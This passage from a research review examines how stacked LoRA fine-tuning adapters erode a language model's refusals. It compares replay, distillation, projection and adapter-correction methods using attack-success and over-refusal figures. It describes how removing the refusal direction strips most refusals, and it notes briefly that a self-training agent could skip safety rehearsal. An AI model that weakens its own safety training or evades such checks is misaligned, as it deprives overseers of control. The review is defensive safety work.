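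*Unforgotten Safety* and the three-adapter study used the same distillation loss, yet attack success on Mistral was 7.1% in the first and 46.7% in the second. The main difference is probably the model whose scores they copied. Alssum and colleagues used a model that had just been trained on 10,000 safety examples, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a commercial Mistral that complied with half of all harmful requests.

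The gradients explain why distillation cannot repair such a model. For a single word, let f be the current model's scores, z the released model's scores, p the probabilities that follow from f, and y a list with 1 for the correct word and 0 for every other. Leaving out averaging constants, the gradients with respect to f are

replay: p − y

distillation: 2(f − z)

When training on the first adapter begins, f equals z, so the distillation gradient is zero. It stays zero until task training moves the scores, and then it points back towards the released model. The replay gradient is nonzero from the start unless the model is already certain of every word in the stored answer. Replay can therefore make the model both safer and more cautious than it was originally.

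The choice of stored requests doesn't change this. The released Mistral already handled all of them correctly, so distillation preserved those answers but did not train the model to refuse the many other harmful requests it complied with. Distillation also preserves Llama-3's excessive caution. It suits an operator who wants the released model to stay as it is.

### Reducing the extra refusals

Training on refusals teaches a model to associate refusing with everything the harmful requests have in common, including harmless wording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such cues refusal triggers. If most of the stored harmful requests begin "Write a detailed guide", a request for a detailed guide to pruning roses could set off a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured how strongly training on one request changes the answer to another, and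 found the effect particularly strong between toxic requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Early in the safety training of a small Qwen2.5 model, the probability of refusing even a normal request reached about 10%.

Storing a larger share of harmless examples for rehearsal reduces over-refusal but lets more attacks succeed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replaced their 70:30 mix of harmful and harmless examples with an equal split, using Mistral, both training signals and two task orders. Over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in ordinary safety training. Adding one harmless request phrased like an attack for every harmful request lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal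 rates on two sets of such harmless requests from 74–84% to 30–51%, while attack success rose by three to five percentage points.

The content of the stored answers matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on the reasons for declining refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements, with or without reasons. This held with 256 to 2,048 safety examples. In earlier experiments, refusals that gave reasons also survived later training better than fixed ones. They are therefore a sensible choice for a replay store, though nobody seems to have tried them across a stack of adapters.

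### Does a preserved refusal direction show preserved safety?

Checking whether the model's internal refusal direction has stayed the same would take less work than counting refusals, which requires thousands of model answers and a judge. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado estimated this direction after each adapter by subtracting the average activation on 112 harmless requests from the average on 112 harmful ones, at one middle layer. They compared it with the released model's direction using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change.

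| Training | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: attack success | Llama-3: cosine | Llama-3: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

Replay produced the lowest attack success and moved the direction furthest, by about 44 degrees on Mistral. Training without protection moved it almost as far, about 43 degrees, but produced the highest attack success. The last two rows also suggest that the cosine is an unreliable safety check, since on Mistral they differ by only 0.016 in cosine but by almost 40 points in attack success.

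The researchers also removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations and counted refusals of 60 toxic requests. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the released Llama-3 and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after replay. The refusals that replay taught Llama-3 therefore hardly depend on the direction the researchers extracted. They may depend on a different direction, on several, or on another layer, but the researchers tested only one layer, so they can't tell which.

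*RefusalGuard* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps safety-related activations stable during training. It reports attack success close to that of the released models. The two results are compatible, because distillation also kept the direction nearly fixed and the behaviour near its starting point. A stable direction may well indicate that the model still behaves much as it did at release, which is reassuring only if the released model was safe. A large change is even less informative, because refusal can either decrease or increase when the direction changes.

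### Why a plain 10% mix did worse

Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2 on five tasks in sequence, adding 10% safety examples from BeaverTails, another public collection, for each task and otherwise training as usual. The safety score started at 91.4 and fell to 82.5, 73.8, 64.8, 57.2 and 50.9 after successive tasks. Without the safety examples, it was 43.6 after three tasks and 24.9 after five. Adding them therefore slowed the decline considerably but did not stop it, and each task still removed between 10% and 12% of the remaining score.

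The amount of safety data doesn't explain the gap between this result and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's, because about 9% of their training examples came from their store of safety data. The two groups also trained their adapters in nearly the same way. Three other differences could matter.

Whether rehearsal works depends partly on the source of the safety examples. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) also mixed 10% of BeaverTails into ordinary task data, which made three of their four models less safe than training with no safety examples. Averaged over five tasks, harmful answers rose from 6.3% to 31.6% for Llama-3 and from 16.4% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5. Another public collection, Aegis, helped the same two models. BeaverTails contains unsafe answers as well as safe ones, and Alssum and colleagues took their contaminating examples from its dangerous part. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*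 (2025) got better results from a version of BeaverTails that kept only refusals of harmful requests than from the full set. Choosing 150 refusals spread across categories of harm gave a harmfulness score of 1.19, compared with 1.48 for a random choice and 2.37 with no safety data.

Rehearsal methods also differ in how much each stored example counts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average the error on stored examples separately, then add it to the task error. If a batch contains fifteen task examples and one stored example, the stored one counts as much as the other fifteen together. In a plain mix, it would count for about a sixteenth of the total if the answers are of similar length.

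The measures also differ. If Guo, Wu and Yiu's score is an average of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, some of the decline may have come from truthfulness and bias, which refusal examples do not cover. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with safety examples mixed in refused only 49.3% of harmful requests with an adversarial suffix after three tasks. The source of the safety examples seems the most likely main cause. In *Unforgotten Safety*, simply mixing in safety examples kept attack success between 5.8% and 7.2% even when the task data was contaminated, though only for one update.

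Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataRx* that, even within one collection, requests the model currently answers unsafely help more than requests it already refuses. They scored each answer by how closely its internal representation resembles a typical refusal rather than a typical compliant answer, then chose examples whose reference answer scored much higher than the model's own. When they added 1% of BeaverTails chosen this way, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 13.7% of the time on average over seven tasks, compared with 59.2% for a random 1%.

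This seems to conflict with the success of a store that held only requests the released model already handled correctly. With 500 well-written examples and a high weight, easy requests were evidently enough. Selection probably matters most when the store is small or its examples vary in quality. In a long stack, an operator could repeat the selection before each adapter, because the requests the model gets wrong will change.

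### Leaving out the most disruptive task examples

An operator can also protect refusal without any safety data by being choosier about the task data. Bach and colleagues had found that examples with large gradients do the most damage, and they turned this into a training method. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the error on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%.
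2. Calculate the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the fifth of the original batch whose gradients are closest to the median.

They tested the method on sequences of four tasks and averaged attack success over the four stages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
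| The middling fifth | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The KL penalty, which discourages the model's predictions from moving away from those of the released model, barely helped here. Training on a random fifth of the data shows how much of the benefit came from using less data, which was nearly half on Llama-3.1. The rest came from the choice of examples, as did most of the benefit on the other two models.

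Selection hardly reduced task performance. Llama-3.1 averaged 46.4% on its tasks, compared with 46.5% when it trained on everything, and both Qwen models did better with selection. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead lowered attack success further, to 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but also lowered task performance by one or two points.

Selection reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 had started at 2.1% and 3.2% on the same collection of harmful requests. The method also requires 51% more computation, and the tests did not include over-refusal. In general instruction data, the examples with the largest gradients tend to have very short answers, and those with the smallest tend to have long ones. The method discards both groups, so an adapter might learn less about giving very short or long answers. Selection and rehearsal work on different parts of the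 training data, so they could be combined, and the combination is well worth testing on stacked adapters.

### Who holds the safety data?

Rehearsal is easiest when the company that made the model also runs the training. Alssum and colleagues assume this arrangement, in which a customer uploads task data and the provider adds its own safety examples, trains the adapter and hosts the result. The customer never sees the safety data and can't leave it out. The provider doesn't need to trust the customer's data completely, since distillation held attack success on Llama-2 to 4.8% even when 30% of the uploaded maths data was harmful.

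Users who download an open model and train their own adapters usually lack its safety data, because developers rarely publish that data even when they publish the weights. Of the four models that Fang and colleagues tested, only OLMo2 came with its training data. Users can still apply distillation, because the released weights let them calculate the model's scores on any set of requests. Replay also requires good answers to those requests, and public collections can work badly, as the BeaverTails results show.

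Fang and colleagues have the released model write its own safety examples by inventing requests on given safety topics and answering them. Filters remove duplicates and irrelevant requests, and a second model finds the unsafe answers, which the researchers revise instead of discarding. When these examples made up 10% of the training data, harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.6% on Llama-3 and from 45.5% to 13.7% on Mistral, compared with task training alone. On OLMo2, the generated examples worked about as well as the original safety examples, with harmful answer rates of 0.5% and 0.6% respectively.

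This largely solves the problem of access, at least for one update, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on one language task and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which could easily increase when unsafe answers are replaced with refusals.

Access to safety examples also doesn't ensure that anyone uses them. Users have good reason to skip rehearsal, because it takes extra computing time, brings no visible gain on the task and may make the agent refuse more of their harmless requests. An agent that trains itself could skip it too, unless the operator builds the safety examples into a training process that the agent can't change.

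Whoever supplies the examples decides which behaviour the model rehearses. The stored examples in these experiments were chat requests and written answers, with no tool use and no agents reporting their own mistakes. Earlier work found that chat-based safety training could leave a model misaligned when it acted as an agent, so an operator would probably also need to store records of agents declining harmful actions.

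## Can skills and safety be kept in separate parts of the weights?

Rehearsal repairs refusal while a new skill is disturbing it. Other methods try to prevent the disturbance. They assume that refusal depends mostly on a few directions in the weights, each a particular combination of changes to many weights, and that a model can learn new skills in the remaining directions. The second assumption seems easy to meet because the model has billions of weights.

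### Removing the safety part of each step

Suppose a model has only two weights and its refusals depend only on the first. The safety direction is then (1, 0). If the gradient for a new task is (3, 4), strict projection removes the part along the safety direction, leaving (0, 4) for training. A half-relaxed version keeps half of that part, leaving (1.5, 4).

Projection slows learning more when the task and refusal overlap more. For very small steps, the task error falls at a speed proportional to the dot product of the original gradient and the one used for training. This dot product is 25 without projection, 20.5 with the half-relaxed version and 16 with the strict one, so strict projection reduces the learning speed on this task to 64% of normal. Strict projection would not slow learning on a task with the gradient (0, 4), but it would prevent learning on a task with the gradient (3, 0).

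Guo, Wu and Yiu built SafeAnchor, the method they compared with their unprotected stack, around this kind of projection. For each new adapter, it works as follows:

1. Find the safety directions. For each of 500 safety examples, calculate the gradient g in the adapter's parameters. Some examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair harmless requests with helpful answers. The average of ggᵀ over all the examples is the Fisher information matrix F, and its main eigenvectors are the directions in which a small change would most affect these answers. Keep enough of them to cover 90% of the variance, which takes about eight per layer.
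2. Train the adapter on the task, removing most of each gradient's component along those directions. The projection is stricter in layers where F is larger.
3. During this training, add an anchor loss, a KL penalty on changes to the model's predictions on the safety examples. It compares the model with the version that existed just before this adapter, not with the released model.
4. Test the result on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen below 95% of the released model's, train for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety and task examples.
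5. Recalculate the safety directions, combine them with the old ones and keep the strongest.

Adding these parts one at a time shows how much each contributes. The scores are for Llama-2 after training on medicine, law and code. Llama-2 as released scored 91.4 for safety and 38.2 on the tasks.

| Training | Safety score | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
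| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed projection and anchor loss | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| All of these and repair | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Projection accounts for most of the safety preserved, since the repair step ran after only 3 of 15 adapters. The whole procedure took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. Relaxing the projection unexpectedly raised the safety score by 2.8 points. It should have lowered the score, because it lets more of the task gradient into the safety directions. Guo, Wu and Yiu don't explain the increase, but perhaps a strictly projected adapter has to move further in other directions to learn the same task.

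They also ran several older methods on the same sequence:

| Method | Safety after three adapters | Safety after five | Task score after three | Refusals with an adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 43.6 | 24.9 | 62.7 | 31.2% |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | not tested | 60.1 | 34.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | not tested | 57.8 | 44.7% |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 54.6% |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 81.6 | 61.4 | 78.4% |

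O-LoRA trains each adapter in directions that earlier adapters have not used. This protects skills from one another, but not the released model's refusals, which aren't in any of the adapters. As expected, O-LoRA barely helps. SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with a gradient from safety examples, much as A-GEM does. SafeAnchor protects several directions at once, whether or not the task conflicts with them at that moment. With only its projection, and no anchor loss or repair, SafeAnchor scored 15 points higher than SafeGrad.

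SafeAnchor's score still fell by about two points per adapter, from 91.4 to 89.8, 87.1, 85.2, 83.4 and finally 81.6. At that rate, it would be about 72 after ten adapters and 52 after twenty, though nobody has tested sequences that long. The order of the first three tasks made little difference, with final scores between 83.9 and 85.2. On Mistral, three adapters lowered the score from 88.7 to 82.6. Guo, Wu and Yiu did not report over-refusal, so some of the protection may come from the model refusing more often in general.

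The repair step adds to the doubts about how the safety score was calculated. The paper reports that every repair brought the refusal rate back above 86.8%, so no model should have finished a task below that level. If the safety score were a refusal rate, as its starting value suggests, it could hardly average 85.2 after three adapters, unless the monitor and the final test used different requests. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact scores.

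### Correcting an adapter after training

SafeAnchor has to control the training. Safe LoRA corrects a finished adapter, so an operator can apply it to one that somebody else trained. Let V be the released weights minus the pretrained weights. Safe LoRA builds the matrix that SafeMERGE later adopted,

P = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and compares each update ΔW with PΔW. If their cosine similarity is no higher than a threshold τ, it replaces ΔW with PΔW. SafeMERGE blends in a safe adapter at this point, whereas Safe LoRA adds nothing.

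Safe LoRA and SafeAnchor are opposites in the same way as SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge. SafeAnchor removes the part of an update that lies in the safety directions, while Safe LoRA keeps only that part. An adapter that exactly reversed the developer's training would lie entirely within the directions Safe LoRA keeps, so Safe LoRA could rescale it but would not remove it.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA to their saved stacks of three unprotected adapters. On Llama-3, with τ at 0.5, average attack success fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, and refusals of harmless requests on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. They describe this as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Before the adapters were added, the released model's rates were 5.8% and 72.4%, so the correction moved both measures slightly more than halfway back to their starting values. The same would happen if the correction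 simply cancelled about half of the stack's effect.

On Mistral, the same threshold didn't help at all. Average attack success was 72.4% with the correction and 69.6% without it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then varied the threshold for one task order:

| Threshold τ | Attack success on Mistral |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% |
| 1.0 | 50.4% |
| (released model) | 52.1% |

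A cosine can't exceed 1, so the last setting corrects every update. It returned the model almost exactly to the rate it had at release, but it may have done so either by restoring the safety training or by erasing most of what the adapters had learned. The second is quite possible, because the mapping is not an exact projection and also rescales whatever it keeps. The researchers did not measure task performance with Safe LoRA, so we can't tell which happened from their results. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's comparison, Safe LoRA recovered 37% of the lost safety score and gave up 20% of the gain in task scores, which suggests it does slightly better than undoing all the learned changes equally.

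Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replace the threshold with a gradual correction. They split an update into four parts, according to whether it reads from and writes to the directions that the developer's training used. The part that does both stays as it is. CSULoRA multiplies each of the others by

1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

where E is the squared size of that part, and E_ref is the squared size of the untouched part plus 5% of the total. Suppose the total is 100 and the untouched part is 10, so that E_ref is 15. A part with a squared size of 50 shrinks to 23% of its strength, while a part with a squared size of 2 keeps 88%. CSULoRA then compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

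Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested this on single adapters trained on 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. Each cell gives attack success, then the average instruction-following score.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2.7% / 73.6% | 2.5% / 76.5% |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.6% / 83.0% | 48.9% / 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% / 80.9% | 4.0% / 85.1% |
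| CSULoRA | 1.7% / 79.2% | 1.4% / 85.8% |

Safe LoRA repaired Gemma but did nothing useful for Llama at the same threshold, another sign of how sensitive the method is to that setting. CSULoRA worked on both, although on Llama it lost 40% of the improvement in following instructions. The researchers detected refusals with a phrase search, ran one random seed and did not report over-refusal. It would also help to see results for an adapter shrunk by the same overall amount in every direction. If that did as well, the choice of directions would not explain the improvement in safety.

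The experiment provides little evidence about a stack of adapters trained on harmless tasks. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues added the unsafe examples because they found that harmless training damaged safety inconsistently. In a sequential stack, an operator would also have to correct each adapter before training the next one, because a later correction would change the model that the subsequent adapters were trained on.

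### Safety in an adapter of its own

An operator can also put extra safety training into a separate adapter. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for released models using only 4,000 disguised harmful requests paired with safe answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on the WildJailbreak collection fell from 18.3% to 0.5%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 53.5%. Training all the weights on the same examples reduced attack success even further, but lowered the MMLU score to 9.3%.

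They also tested repeated patching, in which a developer finds new attacks and trains the model against them. They divided 15 types of attack into three groups and added one group per round:

| Model | Released | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 32.6% | 21.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 1.5% |

These are attack success rates on WildJailbreak. After all three rounds, MMLU scores had fallen by less than a point on either model. The main results don't include over-refusal. This is a serious gap because replaying refusals made Mistral refuse most of the harmless requests on OR-Bench-hard.

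To explain the small loss of ability, Mou and colleagues compared the eight main directions of each safety update with those of the original matrix it modified. The highest similarity between the two sets was usually below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 when they trained all the weights. An adapter trained on finance or code resembled the original matrices more than the safety adapter did.

But this experiment adds safety to a model that already has its skills. A growing stack adds skills after safety training, which is probably much harder, since Ung and colleagues found that later ordinary tasks harmed performance on safety tasks far more than later safety tasks harmed performance on ordinary ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) also uses the easier order, adding safety last. It estimates which directions matter for reasoning, coding and other general abilities, and keeps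 safety training out of them.

*LoRI* (Zhang, You et al., 2025) tests both merging adapters and training them in sequence, starting with safety. The method fills A with random numbers, as LoRA does, but freezes it and trains only B. A sparse version trains only a tenth of B's entries, chosen separately for each task. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so adapters with different random A matrices are nearly perpendicular.

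Zhang, You and colleagues gave the pretrained Llama-3-8B four adapters, for language understanding, maths, code and safety. The safety adapter alone refused 92.8% of harmful requests with LoRI and 91.6% with ordinary LoRA. After a weighted merge of all four adapters, the rates fell to 86.6% and 84.4%. LoRI helped code much more than safety. The model with merged LoRI adapters solved 62.2% of Python problems within ten attempts, compared with 22.3% for merged LoRA adapters. They conclude that merging in a safety adapter may not be enough where an operator needs strong guarantees.

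Perpendicular adapters can still cancel each other's effects. Suppose a safety adapter reads one input number and adds 1 to a refusal score, while a skill adapter reads a different input number and subtracts 1 from the same score. Their matrices are perpendicular because they read different inputs, but a request that activates both inputs leaves the refusal score unchanged.

In the other test, Zhang, You and colleagues trained an adapter on safety and then continued training it on one of the three skills. Ordinary LoRA lost much of its safety training, and lost the most after training on language understanding, which had about 170,000 examples. Sparse LoRI kept the most safety training. It even refused more often than the dense LoRI adapter trained only on safety, but it learned the new skills less well. Each model learned only one skill after safety, so this test did not involve a stack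 either.

A dedicated safety adapter can be deleted or left unloaded. In the LoRI experiments it contained all the safety training, so deleting it would leave a pretrained model with none. Mou and colleagues' patches are added to released models, which would keep their original refusals if the patch were deleted. In a switched stack, a router that picks the most useful adapter for the task will never pick the safety adapter, because it doesn't help with any task. The operator therefore has to load it for every request, in a way that neither the router nor the agent can change.

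Other adapters can also outweigh the safety adapter. If an operator averages ten adapters, the safety adapter has a tenth of its original strength. Giving it a larger share protects refusal better but leaves a smaller share for the skill adapters, and any fixed share may be wrong if one skill adapter is much larger than the others.

A safety adapter's place in a sequential stack matters because of how the adapters are trained. Finished adapters add up to the same final weights in any order, but a skill adapter trained on top of a safety adapter can learn to counteract it, just as it can counteract the released model's refusals. Training the safety adapter last avoids this, since it learns with all the skills in place. The operator would then have to retrain it after every new skill, which amounts to rehearsal in a separate step and probably carries the same risk of extra refusals.

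### Are safety directions separate from ability?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) make the main case against the idea that skills and safety can be kept in separate parts of the weights. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they took the difference between the released and pretrained weights and extracted its main directions, as many safety methods do.

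They then trained the models on either maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those main directions. This preserved more of the maths skill than keeping an equally large random part, but also more of the harmfulness. Changes in these directions seem to have a strong effect whatever the training teaches.

They next trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples and tried to remove the harmful part. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B, with harmfulness scored from 1 to 5.

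| Version | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 74% | 1.30 |
| Full update | 81% | 1.96 |
| Half the directions, chosen from the developer's training | 75% | 1.60 |
| Half the directions, chosen at random | 75% | 1.48 |

Both halves lost nearly all of the new maths skill. Choosing the directions from the developer's training did no better than choosing them at random, and left the model slightly more harmful. That fits the Safe LoRA results on Llama-3, where the correction seemed to undo good and bad changes together.

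Ponkshe and colleagues then looked for another set of directions specific to safety. If one existed, updates that add safety and updates that remove it should both use it heavily, and so overlap with each other. In the released models, the maths and harmful-answer updates overlapped most. In models the researchers trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful-answer update.

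Their test of internal activations is less convincing. They found that harmful and harmless prompts activate largely the same main directions, and that activations from two sets of harmful prompts aren't always more similar to each other than to those from maths prompts. But two groups can share almost all their main directions and still differ clearly along a minor one. The probes described earlier show that such a difference exists, because they could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in models that had stopped refusing.

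Research from 2026 is mixed. *LSSF* (2026) still builds its repair on a shared low-rank safety subspace. Its proof assumes that the part of safety training that suppresses general ability has no effect on safety, so it can't show that skills and safety are separable.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether existing methods find the same safety-critical weights from different safety data. They applied each method to ten datasets and divided the number of weights or neurons found every time by the number found at least once. A perfect match would score 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. They could not reproduce the published results for a fourth method, which works on whole layers.

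Those scores look worse than they are, because the measure becomes very strict with ten datasets. If ten regions of equal size shared 80% of their members and the other 20% were unique to each, the score would be only 0.29. It is more worrying that, for one method on Llama-2, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.16 after the researchers removed everything that also mattered for harmless requests. The part common to all the datasets was therefore largely needed for ordinary ability too.

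Guo, Chen and colleagues found that safety is slightly more concentrated than ability. In the model they examined before safety training, a single direction per block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. By another count, refusals depended on 8 main directions and science questions on 11. Both counts are tiny compared with the size of the model, but small sets of directions can still overlap.

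*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) measured such an overlap in activations. The cosine between the directions for better reasoning and for refusal was consistently negative, averaging about −0.13. This means that about 2% of a change along the reasoning direction, measured by squared size, falls along the refusal direction. Because that part consistently points away from refusal, small losses of safety could add up rather than cancel out.

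Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that projection must reduce skill about as much as it preserves safety. SafeAnchor's results contradict this. Its strict projection prevented 75% of the fall in the safety score and lost 18% of the gain in task scores. Timing may explain the difference. Deleting part of a finished update also deletes any skill stored there, but a model that trains with the projection in place can learn the same skill in another way. Safe LoRA's results in the same study fit this explanation. It projects the update after training, and it lost about as much skill as strict projection but recovered only half as much safety.

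Safety does not appear to have its own separate place in the weights, but it is still plausible that a model can often learn a skill while mostly avoiding the directions that refusal depends on. The evidence for this comes largely from one study with an inconsistent safety score, and a replication that reports refusals directly is badly needed.

### Why protected stacks still lose refusal

SafeAnchor's eight or so directions per layer carry 90% of the measured variance, yet the safety score keeps falling. The 90% describes gradients on 500 examples, and it doesn't mean that 90% of refusal is safe. If an update moves the weights by d₁, d₂ and so on along the different directions, the safety error rises by about

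½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where each λ is the sensitivity of one direction. Moving one unit along a protected direction with a sensitivity of 9 costs 4.5. Moving three units along an unprotected direction with a sensitivity of 1 costs the same. A task that can't use the protected directions may well travel further along the others.

Protecting more directions improves safety only a little. When Guo, Wu and Yiu raised the coverage from 90% to 95%, the safety score after three adapters rose from 85.2 to 85.9, and the task score fell from 61.4 to 59.8. The safety score was still 5.5 points below the released model's, so the unprotected directions are probably not the main cause of the drop.

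The safety directions also move as the model learns. After each adapter, the recalculated directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.91 with the previous ones, and over three adapters the similarity was 0.82. Without recalculation, the final safety score was 80.1 instead of 85.2. SafeAnchor updates the directions only between adapters, but Guo, Chen and colleagues found that sensitivity can change much sooner. After just 100 harmless examples, one matrix in the last layer became 11.2 times as sensitive for refusals, compared with 1.2 times for science questions.

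*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on a task can damage refusal even if the task's first gradient is exactly perpendicular to the safety directions. The gradient changes as the weights move, and the curvature of the task's error can bend the path towards those directions. Under the paper's assumptions, the distance moved along the safety directions grows at least with the square of training time t. The safety error grows with the square of that distance, so early in training it grows at least in proportion to t⁴. If it grew exactly in proportion to t⁴, doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

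This is a good argument against checking only the first gradient, or checking a new task once before training. It applies less directly to SafeAnchor, which projects the task gradient at every step and so blocks most movement along the directions it has measured. The theory also assumes that the starting model gives ideal answers to every safety request. No released model does, though Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions are enough.

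Even so, projecting the gradient doesn't guarantee that the weights won't move along the safety directions. SafeAnchor passes the projected gradient to AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each parameter's step separately. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of two weights. A step of (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged. But if AdamW halves the second number because that weight has had larger gradients in the past, the step becomes (1, −0.5) and the sum changes by 0.5. An operator could avoid this by projecting the optimiser's step instead of the gradient.

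A simpler weakness of the anchor loss is that it compares each model with its immediate predecessor, so any damage from the previous adapter becomes part of the standard. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's distillation avoids this by always using the released model's scores as the target. Combining that fixed target with SafeAnchor's projection would be an easy improvement to test.

### Could a long stack run out of room?

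Judging by the number of directions alone, SafeAnchor seems unlikely to run out of space. A rank-16 adapter for one of Llama-2's attention matrices has 131,072 parameters, and SafeAnchor protects about eight directions among them. Even if every new adapter added eight new directions, it would take 16,384 adapters to fill the space. In practice, the number of protected directions stayed near eight because SafeAnchor drops the weakest ones when it combines the old set with the new. Some of the dropped directions may still matter for refusal.

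Methods that also separate the skills from one another run out of room much sooner. With O-LoRA, 256 adapters of rank 16 would use up all 4,096 directions of a typical matrix. Sparse LoRI trains a tenth of B's entries for each task, so ten tasks would fill B if they never shared an entry. LoRI does allow sharing, and Zhang, You and colleagues found that two tasks share about 1% of B's entries, as they would if each task's tenth were chosen at random. At that rate, training nine skills in turn on top of a safety adapter would leave only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the safety entries untouched.

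The useful directions could run out long before the free ones do. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right that the same directions are especially effective for safety, harm and maths, then protecting them forces every new skill into less effective directions, so learning would be slower or need larger adapters. SafeAnchor showed no sign of this after five adapters, when its average task score was 58.9, compared with 57.8 for the unprotected model. For longer sequences, Guo, Wu and Yiu suggest watching for when the number of protected directions starts to grow or projection cancels most of the task gradient. An operator can record both during training with almost no extra computation.

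## How can an operator check that a growing stack is still safe?

None of the protections so far keeps refusal fully intact through a long series of updates, so an operator has to keep measuring it. A test before release covers only one set of weights, and the next adapter changes them. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and Arike expect regular tests of an updated agent to take a lot of resources. They think some companies may skip recreating the conditions of real use and hope that simpler tests will be enough.

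A switched stack is much harder to test. If a router can turn each of n adapters on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible models, or 1,024 for ten adapters and over a million for twenty. An operator can avoid most of these by limiting how many adapters the router may use at once. With a limit of two, ten adapters allow only 56 combinations: the released model, ten single adapters and 45 pairs. If one test took ten minutes, testing all 1,024 models would take about a week, while testing 56 would take about nine hours. An eleventh adapter would add 1,024 combinations without the limit and 11 with it. Sequential and merged stacks are easier to test because they have only one current version.

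### Comparing with the released model

Suppose an operator lets each update lose up to 5% of the previous version's refusal rate. Every update could pass this test, yet ten updates could leave only 60% of the original rate (0.95¹⁰), and twenty could leave 36%. A model that refused 92% of harmful requests at release could then refuse 55% after ten updates and 33% after twenty. Cursor's fastest schedule fits thirty updates into a week, which could leave 21% of the original rate.

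The operator should compare every version with the released model and set one limit on the total decline over the stack's life, such as a refusal rate no more than 5 points below where it started. SafeAnchor's built-in check already uses the released model as its reference. Comparing each version with the previous one is also useful for finding which adapter caused a decline, but the operator shouldn't use that comparison to decide whether to release a version.

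Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own limit. Heimann and Jacob tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 420 harmful and 350 harmless requests before and after adding a single maths adapter. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, and refusals of harmless ones fell from 19.8% to 7.3%. The gap between the two rates, sometimes used as a single summary score, fell only from 75.7 to 73.7 percentage points, so an operator who tracked the gap alone would have missed nearly all of the change.

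### How many requests does a test need?

A 5% loss is also hard to see in one test. Starting from 92%, it is a fall of 4.6 points. If two versions each answer 200 different harmful requests and both refuse about 92% of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.92 × 0.08 / 200) ≈ 0.053

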